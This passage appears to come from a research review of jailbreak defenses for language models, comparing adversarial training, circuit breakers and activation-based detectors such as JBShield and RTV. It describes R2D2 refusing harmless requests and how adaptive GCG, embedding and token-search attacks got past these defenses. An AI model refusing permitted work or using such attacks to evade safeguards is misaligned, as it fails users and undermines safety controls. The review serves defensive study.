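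R2D2's training still worked well against full-length attacks. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. The rates over all 400 HarmBench requests differ slightly. GCG also failed to make the harmful opening probable, so R2D2 wasn't agreeing at first and then failing to comply. Jain and colleagues had earlier reported a negative result from training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, without updating the attacks as the model changed.

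R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack in the comparison, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as TAP and PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several kinds of attack. Howe and colleagues' classifiers showed similar limits to R2D2's.

### Refusing to tell a story

Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands, such as "Tell me a story", in the same grammatical form as the HarmBench requests. Ordinary Zephyr answered all of them, and R2D2 answered 17. R2D2 would often answer the same request when it was phrased as a polite question. Its refusals thus depended partly on grammar, which also made them less reliable for harmful requests.

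The original evaluation missed R2D2's tendency to refuse harmless questions. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Its scores on knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU also looked normal, because testers usually run these benchmarks without the chat template. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran MMLU with the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions, while Zephyr refused none.

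R2D2's habit of refusing commands doesn't fully explain its GCG result, because frequent refusals alone don't stop GCG. Its refusals must also be unusually hard to overcome. But its 5.9% attack success rate isn't comparable with the rate for a model that answers normal requests.

### How long the training strings need to be

Attackers can use longer strings than the ones a model trained on. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how much this matters. They began with a toy model, a one-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt, and an attacker who alters the examples at the end. They proved an upper limit on the error under attack. The part that depends on the attack is proportional to

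M_test² ÷ M_train⁴ = (√M_test ÷ M_train)⁴

where M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and in the attack. An attacker who alters four times as many examples can be matched by only doubling the number in training.

The team then trained five chat models on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with strings of 5 to 120. For every model, GCG's success rate rose with √M_test ÷ M_train, where M_test and M_train are the lengths of the attack and training strings, and the correlation was above 0.7. Training on 20-token strings reduced the success rate by at least 30% even against 120-token strings.

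The correlations don't establish that the square root is the right form, since any ratio that rises with attack length and falls with training length would probably fit fairly well. The pattern was less reliable for other token-level attacks. On Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and zero for another search, GCQ. Against PAIR, longer training strings gave no extra benefit. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token strings, but only to 55% after training on 50-token strings.

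Short strings save some time, but not a great deal. Training Vicuna took 13.8 hours with 20-token strings and 20.4 hours with 50-token ones.

### Attacking the embeddings

The larger saving comes from continuous adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attack move the embedding of each token in the request by a small amount:

T(x) = all δ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

They set ε relative to the average size of the model's embeddings and ran ten gradient steps per attack. This attack slightly changes the embeddings of the request itself, whereas GCG adds tokens to the request. The altered embeddings generally match no real token, so the model never trains on anything an attacker could type. It was therefore unclear whether this training would help against GCG.

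They tried two methods. CAT uses the toward, away and utility losses, with seven harmless examples for each harmful one. CAPO is a form of preference optimization and needs no harmless examples. With p₀ for the original model's probabilities, it computes

h = log[p(refusal | attacked request) ÷ p₀(refusal | request)] − log[p(harmful answer | attacked request) ÷ p₀(harmful answer | request)]

CAPO loss = (h − 1 ÷ (2β))²

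DPO always rewards a larger h, but this loss is lowest at a fixed target, which is 2 when β is 0.25. At that target, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is about seven times as high for the trained model under attack as for the original model without an attack. Going beyond the target raises the loss again, which helps keep the model from drifting into refusing everything.

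Xhonneux and colleagues report that their methods need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. That is the ratio for CAPO, and the ratio for CAT is about 700. Both ratios assume that R2D2 trains for 2,000 updates, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 updates, the reduction is still very large, at roughly 75 times for CAPO and 177 times for CAT. The figure of 500 is also more plausible, because at the 1,568 seconds per update that Xhonneux and colleagues measured on one A100, 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours, not 128.

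The table shows the results on five models, using 40 HarmBench requests, so one request is 2.5 points.

| Model and method | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after | Harmless requests answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% | 5% | 27.5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% | 5% | 40% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 90% |
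| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% | 17.5% | 90% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75% | 5% | 87.5% | 10% | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, CAT | 42.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

Models trained to resist small changes to their embeddings were also clearly more resistant to GCG. Some also became more resistant to PAIR, though Mistral hardly did. An attack on the embeddings with no size limit still broke every model, which shows that the training hadn't merely made the gradients useless to an attacker.

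### The same training without the attacks

These models also received extra training in refusing, which might have helped by itself. To check, Xhonneux and colleagues repeated the CAPO training on two models without the attacks. They also tried NPO, another preference method, without attacks. The table shows how GCG's success rate changed relative to the original model.

| Training | Gemma 2B | Phi-3-Mini |
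|---|---|---|
| CAPO, with attacks | −52.5 points | −25 points |
| Same loss, no attacks | −2.5 points | +2.5 points |
| NPO, no attacks | 0 points | −2.5 points |

Training without attacks never changed the attack success rate by more than one request. This is about the clearest evidence on any training choice, because the model, the requests and the loss stayed the same. Even with a weak attack of one gradient step instead of ten, CAPO lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points.

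The fixed target in the loss probably explains part of the contrast. The model has little to learn from a plain request because it starts fairly close to the target, while an attack pushes it far away and leaves much more to correct. The experiment therefore shows that more training on refusing plain requests doesn't help, at least for two small models. A stronger penalty or more varied requests might still work.

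### Rewritten requests

Two later studies tested more varied requests. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) used a language model to paraphrase harmful requests persuasively, then applied the embedding attack to the paraphrases. They also trained on the paraphrases alone, and on paraphrases and embedding attacks in separate batches. The results below are for Zephyr 7B, again with 40 requests. The last column uses XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

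| Training | GCG | Persuasive paraphrases | At least one attack succeeds | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 65% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 5% | 40% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases only | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases and CAT in separate batches | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG strings | 2.5% | 0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

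R2D2 and the paraphrase-only model are each strong against the kind of attack they trained on and much weaker against the other kind. Training on paraphrases still lowered GCG's success rate by 30 points, but training on embedding attacks lowered it far more. MixAT resisted GCG no better than CAT did, but it covers both kinds of attack and refuses fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Adding GCG strings to the training improved the results slightly but made training eight times as expensive.

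The last column also shows that CAT has some of R2D2's problem. It answered nearly all of the 40 simple commands but only half of the look-alikes.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual training sets contain too few ways of asking for the same thing. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text and so write a request to fit a given harmful answer. They generated 1,000 requests for each of 100 harmful behaviors, kept the 16 that worked best on the model, and ran continuous adversarial training on those.

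On Llama 3 8B, DAT was no better than CAT against GCG, which had a success rate of 8% against DAT and 4% against CAT. DAT did better when a request counted as broken if any of five attacks succeeded, with 36% of requests broken compared with 88% for CAT. Nearly all of that gap comes from one attack, which uses a diffusion model to write prompts, just as DAT does in training. DAT hadn't simply memorized the harmful requests in the test, because they came from a different collection than the ones it trained on. Without that attack, the rates for the other four add up to at most 18% for DAT and 17% for CAT.

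In DAT's control experiment, training on the diffusion-written requests without embedding attacks lowered GCG's success from 39% to 20%, and adding the embedding attacks lowered it to 8%. This agrees with the paraphrase result on Zephyr. Training on requests that already get past a model's refusals helps, whereas training on plain requests did not, and adding attacks computed against the model itself gives further protection.

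### Attacks on hidden layers

Attacks used in training can also alter activations deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used gradients to find small changes to a model's activations that lead it toward a harmful answer, then trained the model to answer safely despite those changes.

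Latent adversarial training (LAT) has had mixed results in other groups' tests. On Llama 3 8B, Dékány and colleagues measured a GCG success rate of 0% for the released LAT model and 17.5% for one they trained themselves, compared with 47.5% for the undefended model. Hu and colleagues measured 9% with LAT. On Zephyr with LAT, GCG succeeded 20% or 45% of the time, depending on the version, and the version with the 20% rate lost much of its general ability.

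Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, needed no search at all. They had found that GCG, PAIR, an evolutionary attack and human-written jailbreaks all push activations away from the refusal direction. When they reset that direction to its usual level for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working. Their method, ReFAT, imitates this effect of an attack during training. For each harmful request, it replaces the activation h with

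h − (r · h) r + average of (r · h) r over harmless requests

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length one. The request then looks harmless along that direction, and the model has to learn to refuse it from whatever other signs remain. The direction is quick to compute, so the attack costs very little. Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT made three models more resistant to a wide range of attacks.

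### How well the results repeat

The table compares several groups' tests of CAT on the same models. Each cell shows GCG's success rate before and after training.

| Tested by | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 42.5% to 5% | not tested |
| Dékány and colleagues | not tested | 47.5% to 7.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | not tested | 39% to 4% |
| Fu and Wang | 41.0% to 23.6% | 11.2% to 3.4% |
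| Zhang, Birrell and colleagues | 32.5% to 32.5% | 10% to 22.5% |

The last two rows come from *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026). In different tests on Llama 2, CAT removes most of GCG's success, less than half of it, or none. Poor retraining doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Zhang, Birrell and colleagues also tested a released CAT version of Llama 2 and measured a 30% success rate for GCG. Differences in the attack, the requests or the prompt format are more likely causes.

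Attack success rates range from 10% to 47.5% even on the undefended Llama 3 models. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 also varies, from 7.5% in the *MixAT* tests to 60% in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues. On the Mistral and Zephyr models, which start out weak, CAT lowered GCG's success rate by at least 55 percentage points in every test. It is less clear how much CAT helps a model that already resists attacks fairly well.

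### Why changing embeddings helps against tokens

Fu and Wang looked for a theoretical reason why training on altered embeddings protects against real tokens. They took the same kind of toy model as in the work on string length and gave it an embedding matrix W, which turns each input into a vector. Their upper limit on the error under attack is proportional, apart from a constant, to

(1 + M × ρ² ÷ N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) ÷ (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

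The attacker alters M of the N examples by at most ρ each. The singular values of W, σ₁ to σ_d, measure how strongly W stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The size of the changes allowed in training, ε, appears only in the denominator, so a larger ε lowers the limit. This gives reason to expect protection but doesn't prove it, because the actual error can be well below the limit and W itself changes during training.

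The formula also suggests that no singular value should be very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a term to the CAT loss that penalizes uneven singular values:

w × [(σ₁ − mean)² + … + (σ_d − mean)²]

Adding the extra term to CAT lowered GCG's success on Llama 2 from 23.6% to 15.6%, and the model stayed about as helpful. On Vicuna, GCG's success rose slightly, from 12.6% to 16.4%, but the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 37% to 65%. Llama 3.1 became less helpful, with its win rate falling from 46% to 30%.

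If uneven singular values were the problem, changing the added term's weight w should affect GCG's success rate. Fu and Wang varied w from 0.2 to 1.0 and found no steady trend. The success rate stayed between 14% and 19% on Qwen2.5 and between 12% and 17% on Vicuna, except at a weight of 0.6, where Vicuna's rate was 30%. They suggest that their optimizer, AdamW, cancels out the weight because it rescales gradients. That could be true for parameters whose gradient comes almost entirely from the added term, but it doesn't show whether the term is useful.

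Fu and Wang did not test their method without the added term, and their comparison with CAT also changed the weight on the adversarial part of the loss, which was 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in their own method. The lower weight could by itself explain why Vicuna became more helpful and slightly easier to attack. A run with the lower weight and no added term would show whether the embedding matrix contributed to these changes.

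In their tests, CAT also cut Mistral's win rate from 91% to 16%, or to 29% with the extra term. Xhonneux and colleagues had found a much smaller loss on an earlier Mistral version, whose MT-Bench score fell from 6.7 to 5.8.

### Giving hard examples more weight

Ordinary adversarial training averages the loss over all attacked requests, so a few that still get through have little influence. WARDEN, the method that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues propose, weights each example in proportion to

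exp(loss ÷ s)

An example whose loss is 3 higher than another's counts about 20 times as much when s is 1, but 1.35 times as much when s is 10. The method adjusts s during training without changing the attack or the training data.

On Mistral, the better of two variants lowered GCG's success from 55% to 27.5% when added to CAPO, and from 32.5% to 17.5% when added to CAT. The model still answered 95% of harmless requests. Two other gains came with many more refusals of harmless requests. For CAPO on Zephyr, GCG's success fell from 22.5% to 5%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. For CAT on Llama 3, GCG's success fell from 22.5% to zero, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. Putting extra weight on the hardest examples can evidently teach a model to refuse harmless requests as well as attacks.

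An ablation on Mistral suggests that chance also affects the results. With the main component of s fixed at 5, four kinds of attack succeeded 53.6% of the time on average, compared with 44.1% for CAPO without reweighting. A large fixed s should behave much like ordinary averaging, so some of the gap may be noise between training runs.

### What developers do with their own models

Most of this work involves fine-tuning small open models, and developers of large commercial models publish much less. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes adversarial fine-tuning intended to make Gemini resist prompt injection. Google DeepMind then ran adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 and tested the training in combination with other defenses.

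Gemini's adversarial fine-tuning may not strengthen its refusals, just as Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal training left it vulnerable to GCG injections. Google could test this by running the same search for harmful answers on the versions of Gemini from just before and just after the fine-tuning.

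## Defenses that act on internal representations

Adversarial training works best against attacks similar to the ones a model trained on. Circuit breakers are meant to remove that dependence by disrupting the internal states that produce harmful text. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that refusal training leaves those states intact, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still trigger them.

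Disrupting a model's internal states can stop unforeseen attacks only if different attacks produce similar states and a modest sample of harmful text is enough to find them.

### Representation rerouting

Zou and colleagues' training method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set consists of harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safety training, minus any that closely resembled HarmBench requests. The retain set consists of text the model should handle as before, including ordinary conversations and the harmless but alarming-sounding questions from XSTest.

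Llama 3 already refused harmful requests well, so its training data needed two additions. The team put refusals into the retain set so that training wouldn't damage this behavior. They also added harmful answers to the circuit-breaker set without the requests that prompted them, since a request might trigger a refusal and keep the model out of the states the team wanted to disrupt.

Training then goes as follows:

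1. Freeze the original model and make a copy with small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, in its first 21 layers.
2. Run harmful text through both models and compare their activations at layers 10 and 20.
3. Run text from the retain set through both models and compare those activations too.
4. Adjust the adapters to move the copy's activations away from the original's on harmful text and keep them close on the rest.
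5. Repeat with new text, for 150 steps in all.

The two comparisons give two losses:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(new activations, original activations)), on harmful text

retain loss = ‖new activations − original activations‖, on retained text

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The rerouting loss therefore stops pushing once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. At step t of T, the total is

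loss = α × (1 − t ÷ 2T) × rerouting loss + α × (t ÷ 2T) × retain loss

where α is a constant, 10 for Llama 3 and 5 for Mistral. Nearly all the weight is on disruption at first. It then shifts toward retention, until the two losses count equally at the last step.

Training took 20 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with 128 GPU-hours for R2D2, though R2D2's training also turned a base model into a chat model. The 20-minute training involved no attacks, but the team used attack examples from HarmBench's validation set to choose settings such as α.

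### What the first tests found

Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, then tested both models and R2D2 on HarmBench requests. The steering attack in the table directly changes the model's activations along a direction linked to refusal. The average covers ten tests, including four that the table leaves out.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
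|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Altered embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Mistral improved partly because it stopped answering plain harmful requests, but it also became more resistant to GCG's search. GCG overturned at least 73% of the model's refusals before the training and about 7% after it. For Llama 3, the share fell from 37% to 1%.

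R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, the attack it trained on, but much worse on average. Oddly, it complied with 16.5% of plain requests but only 7.8% of requests with a GCG string. Its training paired refusals with attacked requests, so it may have learned to treat the strings as a reason to refuse. The Mistral model with circuit breakers does not show this pattern.

Prefilling and steering did not help attackers much once training had disrupted the internal states that produce the answer, which fits the theory behind the method.

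Circuit breakers had little effect on general benchmark scores. Llama 3's score on MT-Bench, which tests conversational ability, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Mistral's scores also barely changed. Circuit breakers did cause some false refusals. Out of 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to GPT-4, Llama 3 refused 2.2% before the training and 6.2% afterwards, while R2D2 refused 10.6%.

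### Which ingredients matter

Zou and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. For Llama 3, they report the average success rate over six tests.

| Version of the training | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Full method | 2.5% |
| Without the added text that bypasses refusals | 5.8% |
| Without refusals in the retain set | 0.6% |
| Pushing activations toward a new random vector at each step | 9.7% |
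| Pushing activations toward one fixed random vector | training failed |

Leaving refusals out of the retain set made the model harder to attack but less capable, so the full method gives up some robustness to preserve capability. The fixed random vector comes from RMU, an earlier method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Training with this vector failed on Llama 3 but worked on Mistral, where it gave a lower average ASR than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). The cosine loss therefore preserves capability better, but it is not always better at stopping attacks.

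These averages are weak evidence about direct token-level search, because the only GCG strings among the six tests were transferred. Nobody seems to have repeated the ablations with GCG run directly against each version.

Another experiment sorted the examples in the circuit-breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model was most robust on its own category. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities gave more protection against the other categories than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Developers therefore don't have to foresee the attack, but they do have to foresee the kinds of harm and cover them in the training set, as with ordinary safety data.

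### Whether the training has to change internal states

Training with circuit breakers also exposes a model to new harmful text, which could by itself make the model more resistant to attacks. Other methods have to use the same data to separate this effect from that of the circuit breakers.

Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with a defense that reads the original model's activations without changing the model. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize harmful text from those activations, using the circuit-breaker and retain sets. If the probe flagged any token of a reply, the software replaced the reply with a refusal. They set the threshold so that false refusals were about as common as with circuit breakers. With the better of two probes, GCG succeeded on 9.1% of requests for Llama 3 and 14.6% for Mistral, compared with 2.5% and 11.2% for circuit breakers.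 Reading the activations thus gave most of the benefit of changing them. However, the comparison favors the probe, because GCG did not optimize against it and anyone running the weights themselves could switch it off.

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour et al., 2025) compared several training methods on data that included jailbreak prompts. The table gives GCG's success rate. NPO, the preference method that Xhonneux and colleagues also tried, lowers the probability of harmful answers and has no loss term on internal states. RepBend is the paper's own method.

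| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, retrained | 25.0% | 4.4% |
| RMU | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| NPO | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| RepBend | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Circuit breakers, as released | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| R2D2, as released | 8.4% | not tested |

Yousefpour and colleagues argue that NPO does worse against GCG, prefilling and embedding attacks because it acts only on outputs. The Llama 3 results fit that explanation, but the Mistral results don't. On Mistral, NPO resisted GCG better than the retrained circuit breakers did, and its average over the three attacks was also lower (13.6% against 28.1%).

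In the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, NPO had hardly affected GCG. Their results may differ from those of Yousefpour and colleagues because they trained on plain requests, while Yousefpour and colleagues included prompts that get past refusals. If so, some of the robustness credited to circuit breakers comes from their training data. The judge may also have understated how well circuit breakers work, because it can mark a reply as harmful when a model starts to comply and then lapses into nonsense.

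### A stronger attack on embeddings

Zou and colleagues used attacks on embeddings to approximate the worst case, and their models appeared to withstand them. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted this result because an attack that can change a model's inputs without limit should nearly always succeed. Their stronger embedding attack raised the success rate against models with circuit breakers from 15.7% to 100% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 100% on Llama 3.

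The scoring favored the attacker because a request counted as broken if any of up to 20 replies was harmful. With a single reply, the rates were 57.2% and 51.7%, still several times the original figures. Judge errors probably don't explain the result, because a manual check of 20 random replies from both models found only one that the judge had wrongly labeled harmful.

The result shows that circuit breakers do not make harmful answers unreachable. Some inputs evidently still lead to them through internal states that the training missed or disrupted too little.

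The embedding attack's success doesn't rule out a gain against token-level search. An attacker who types text can use only the embeddings of real tokens, while the embedding attack could use any vector. It also succeeded every time on Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B and the first Mistral 7B, none of which has circuit breakers. Its results therefore don't show any difference between Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, although GCG succeeds far more often against Vicuna. Schwinn and Geisler themselves call such attacks unrealistic against a model that a company runs on its own servers, but they matter for public weights, because anyone who has the weights can feed in altered embeddings.

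### Repeated and stronger token-level tests

Two independent groups ran ordinary GCG against the released Llama 3 model with circuit breakers and got nearly the same result as its developers. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) measured attack success rates of 35% for the original Llama 3 and 2% with circuit breakers. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured 31.3% and 2.9% in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. Results for continuous adversarial training varied far more across tests.

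But ordinary GCG is a poor test of this defense, because a model with circuit breakers can agree at first and still fail to give a usable answer. Geisler and colleagues therefore also used a stronger token-level search, which succeeded on 73% of requests with the original Llama 3 and 23% with circuit breakers. On a subset of requests where an attack had already broken the original model, another variant of the search succeeded 50% of the time against circuit breakers. The defense still blocks many attacks that would otherwise succeed, but the 2% figure greatly overstates its strength.

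Even the 23% may be too high as a measure of harm, because many of the successful replies began to stutter partway through. Simko and colleagues ran the same stronger search on 80 requests and scored the replies with two judges.

| Llama 3 8B | HarmBench judge | StrongREJECT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger search, original model | 52.5% | 40.0% |
| Stronger search, circuit breakers | 13.8% | 3.8% |
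| Embedding attack, original model | 100% | 90.2% |
| Embedding attack, circuit breakers | 90.2% | 29.3% |

Against the embedding attack, circuit breakers look nearly useless when scored by one judge and fairly effective when scored by the other. Some researchers think the HarmBench judge tends to score a response by its opening words, even if the rest is incoherent. The choice of judge matters little for most defenses, but it can determine whether circuit breakers appear to work, because their training is designed to produce half-finished answers.

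Circuit breakers are weaker against attacks in readable language. Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests with an adaptive attack that wrote prompts instead of searching over tokens. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and *D-Judge* (2026) later tested five multi-turn attacks. Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of these attacks on Llama 3 8B from 45.6% to 17.0%, a smaller proportional drop than for ordinary GCG.

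### Successors to circuit breakers

The rerouting loss specifies only where activations for harmful text should not be, so two different harmful requests can end up in unrelated places, and either could land near the activations for harmless text. Later methods also specify where the activations should go.

RepBend trains a model to move its activations for harmful text as far as possible from their original values and to make them similar to one another, so that the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text. Other terms in the loss keep harmless behavior close to the original. Simko and colleagues note that the loss keeps falling as the distance grows, so training has to be stopped at the right moment. Yousefpour and colleagues report little decline in general ability. But when Simko and colleagues tested the released Llama 3 version, it scored 49% on school mathematics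 problems, compared with 75% for both the original model and a version trained with circuit breakers.

Simko and colleagues replaced the open-ended push with a triplet loss, which compares distances:

harmful loss = max(0, distance(new, average of new harmful activations) − distance(new, original) + margin)

Here "new" is the trained model's activation for a piece of harmful text. The loss reaches zero once that activation is closer to the new harmful average than to its original value, by at least the margin. A corresponding loss keeps harmless activations near their old values and away from the harmful average. On Llama 3, neither GCG nor the stronger search succeeded on any test request, and the mathematics score fell by only one point.

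The terms that group harmful activations together and separate them from harmless ones seem to contribute to the improvement. The training data also differed from that of the released circuit breakers, but when the team kept the new data and removed these terms, the model performed much like one with circuit breakers. Results on Mistral were weaker, though still better than with circuit breakers, and the team warns that other attacks may succeed.

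How well representation training works also depends on the model and on who does the training. On Mistral, GCG succeeded more than twice as often against the circuit breakers that Yousefpour and colleagues trained as against the released ones. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, followed the published procedure on four models. The fluency of replies fell almost to zero on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B was less affected. The researchers measured fluency on replies to harmful prompts, where incoherence is partly the aim, though a developer might still prefer a clear refusal. The scores therefore don't show that the models became useless for ordinary work.

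### JBShield and its replacement

A defense can also read and adjust internal states while the model runs, without retraining. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found that models still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak succeeds, but a second signal overrides the first and pushes the model toward compliance. They derived a direction in the activations for each signal. The "toxic" direction separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful ones.

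JBShield measures how strongly the toxic and jailbreak directions are present at the last token of a prompt. If both exceed a threshold, it treats the prompt as a jailbreak, strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal, so that the model writes its own safe reply. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues report that this reduced the average success rate of nine attacks on five models from 61% to 2%. Calibration required only 30 jailbreak prompts. They also report that a version of GCG adapted to the defense never succeeded on Llama 3 8B.

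In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built their own adaptive token-level attack. In their main tests on the same model, it succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against JBShield's detector and up to 30.7% against the full defense. Both percentages count only the prompts for which the search produced a candidate string. In the best run, the search produced one for 88 of 100 prompts, so the detector failed on 47 and the full defense on 27. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples didn't restore its protection.

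The two researchers then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It compares the activations with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. From 100 harmless and 100 plain harmful prompts, it learns what these numbers normally look like for each group. For a new prompt with numbers f, it computes the distance to each group's average μ:

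distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

The matrix Σ records how much the 15 numbers vary within the group and how they vary together, so a deviation counts more where the numbers are usually stable. RTV flags a prompt if its distance from both groups exceeds a threshold chosen to give about 5% false alarms. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, because it detects prompts that resemble neither ordinary harmless requests nor ordinary harmful ones.

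RTV caught all 164 attack strings that Derya and Sunar had made against JBShield. That test favored RTV, because the pattern in those strings had inspired its design. Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, and the best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 prompts. It used an average of 515 search steps, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. But the search stopped at 600 steps, and most attempts ran close to that limit, so a longer search might break RTV more often.

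RTV sometimes detects fewer attacks than JBShield when the attacks aren't designed to evade the defense. It detected 88% of ordinary GCG prompts, compared with 98% for JBShield, and 58% of PAIR prompts, compared with 77%. JBShield has an advantage because it is calibrated on examples of each type of attack. All of the RTV results come from Llama 3 8B, and the layers RTV uses would have to be chosen again for a model with a different number of layers.

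JBShield and RTV leave a model's weights unchanged, so they can explain only some of the differences between models. They could make a company's online service harder to attack than the same model run locally, but they can't explain why GCG succeeds more often against one set of public weights than another when a tester runs both without such a defense.

### Use in released models

Circuit breakers change the weights, so they could in principle explain such a difference. Zou and colleagues describe Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that the company Gray Swan AI built with circuit breakers and other ways of controlling representations. In their tests, GCG never succeeded against Cygnet, and the average ASR across attacks was 0.8%. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama 3 on general benchmarks. Because it combines several methods, these results don't show how much each contributed.

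Circuit breakers can't explain Llama 2 Chat's resistance, because Meta released the model in 2023, a year before the method appeared. Llama 3, which Meta trained with SFT and DPO, probably doesn't use them either, since adding them to it sharply cut GCG's success rate. Whether any widely used commercial model relies on similar training is an open question.

Researchers could look for traces of circuit-breaker training in models with public weights. Zou and colleagues found that activations often grew dramatically once circuit breakers took effect, and that the models then produced meaningless text. A tester could start a reply with harmful text and check whether the activations suddenly grow and the model produces nonsense instead of refusing. Both signs together would suggest circuit-breaker training, though successors such as RepBend, which steer the model toward a refusal, would be harder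 to recognize.
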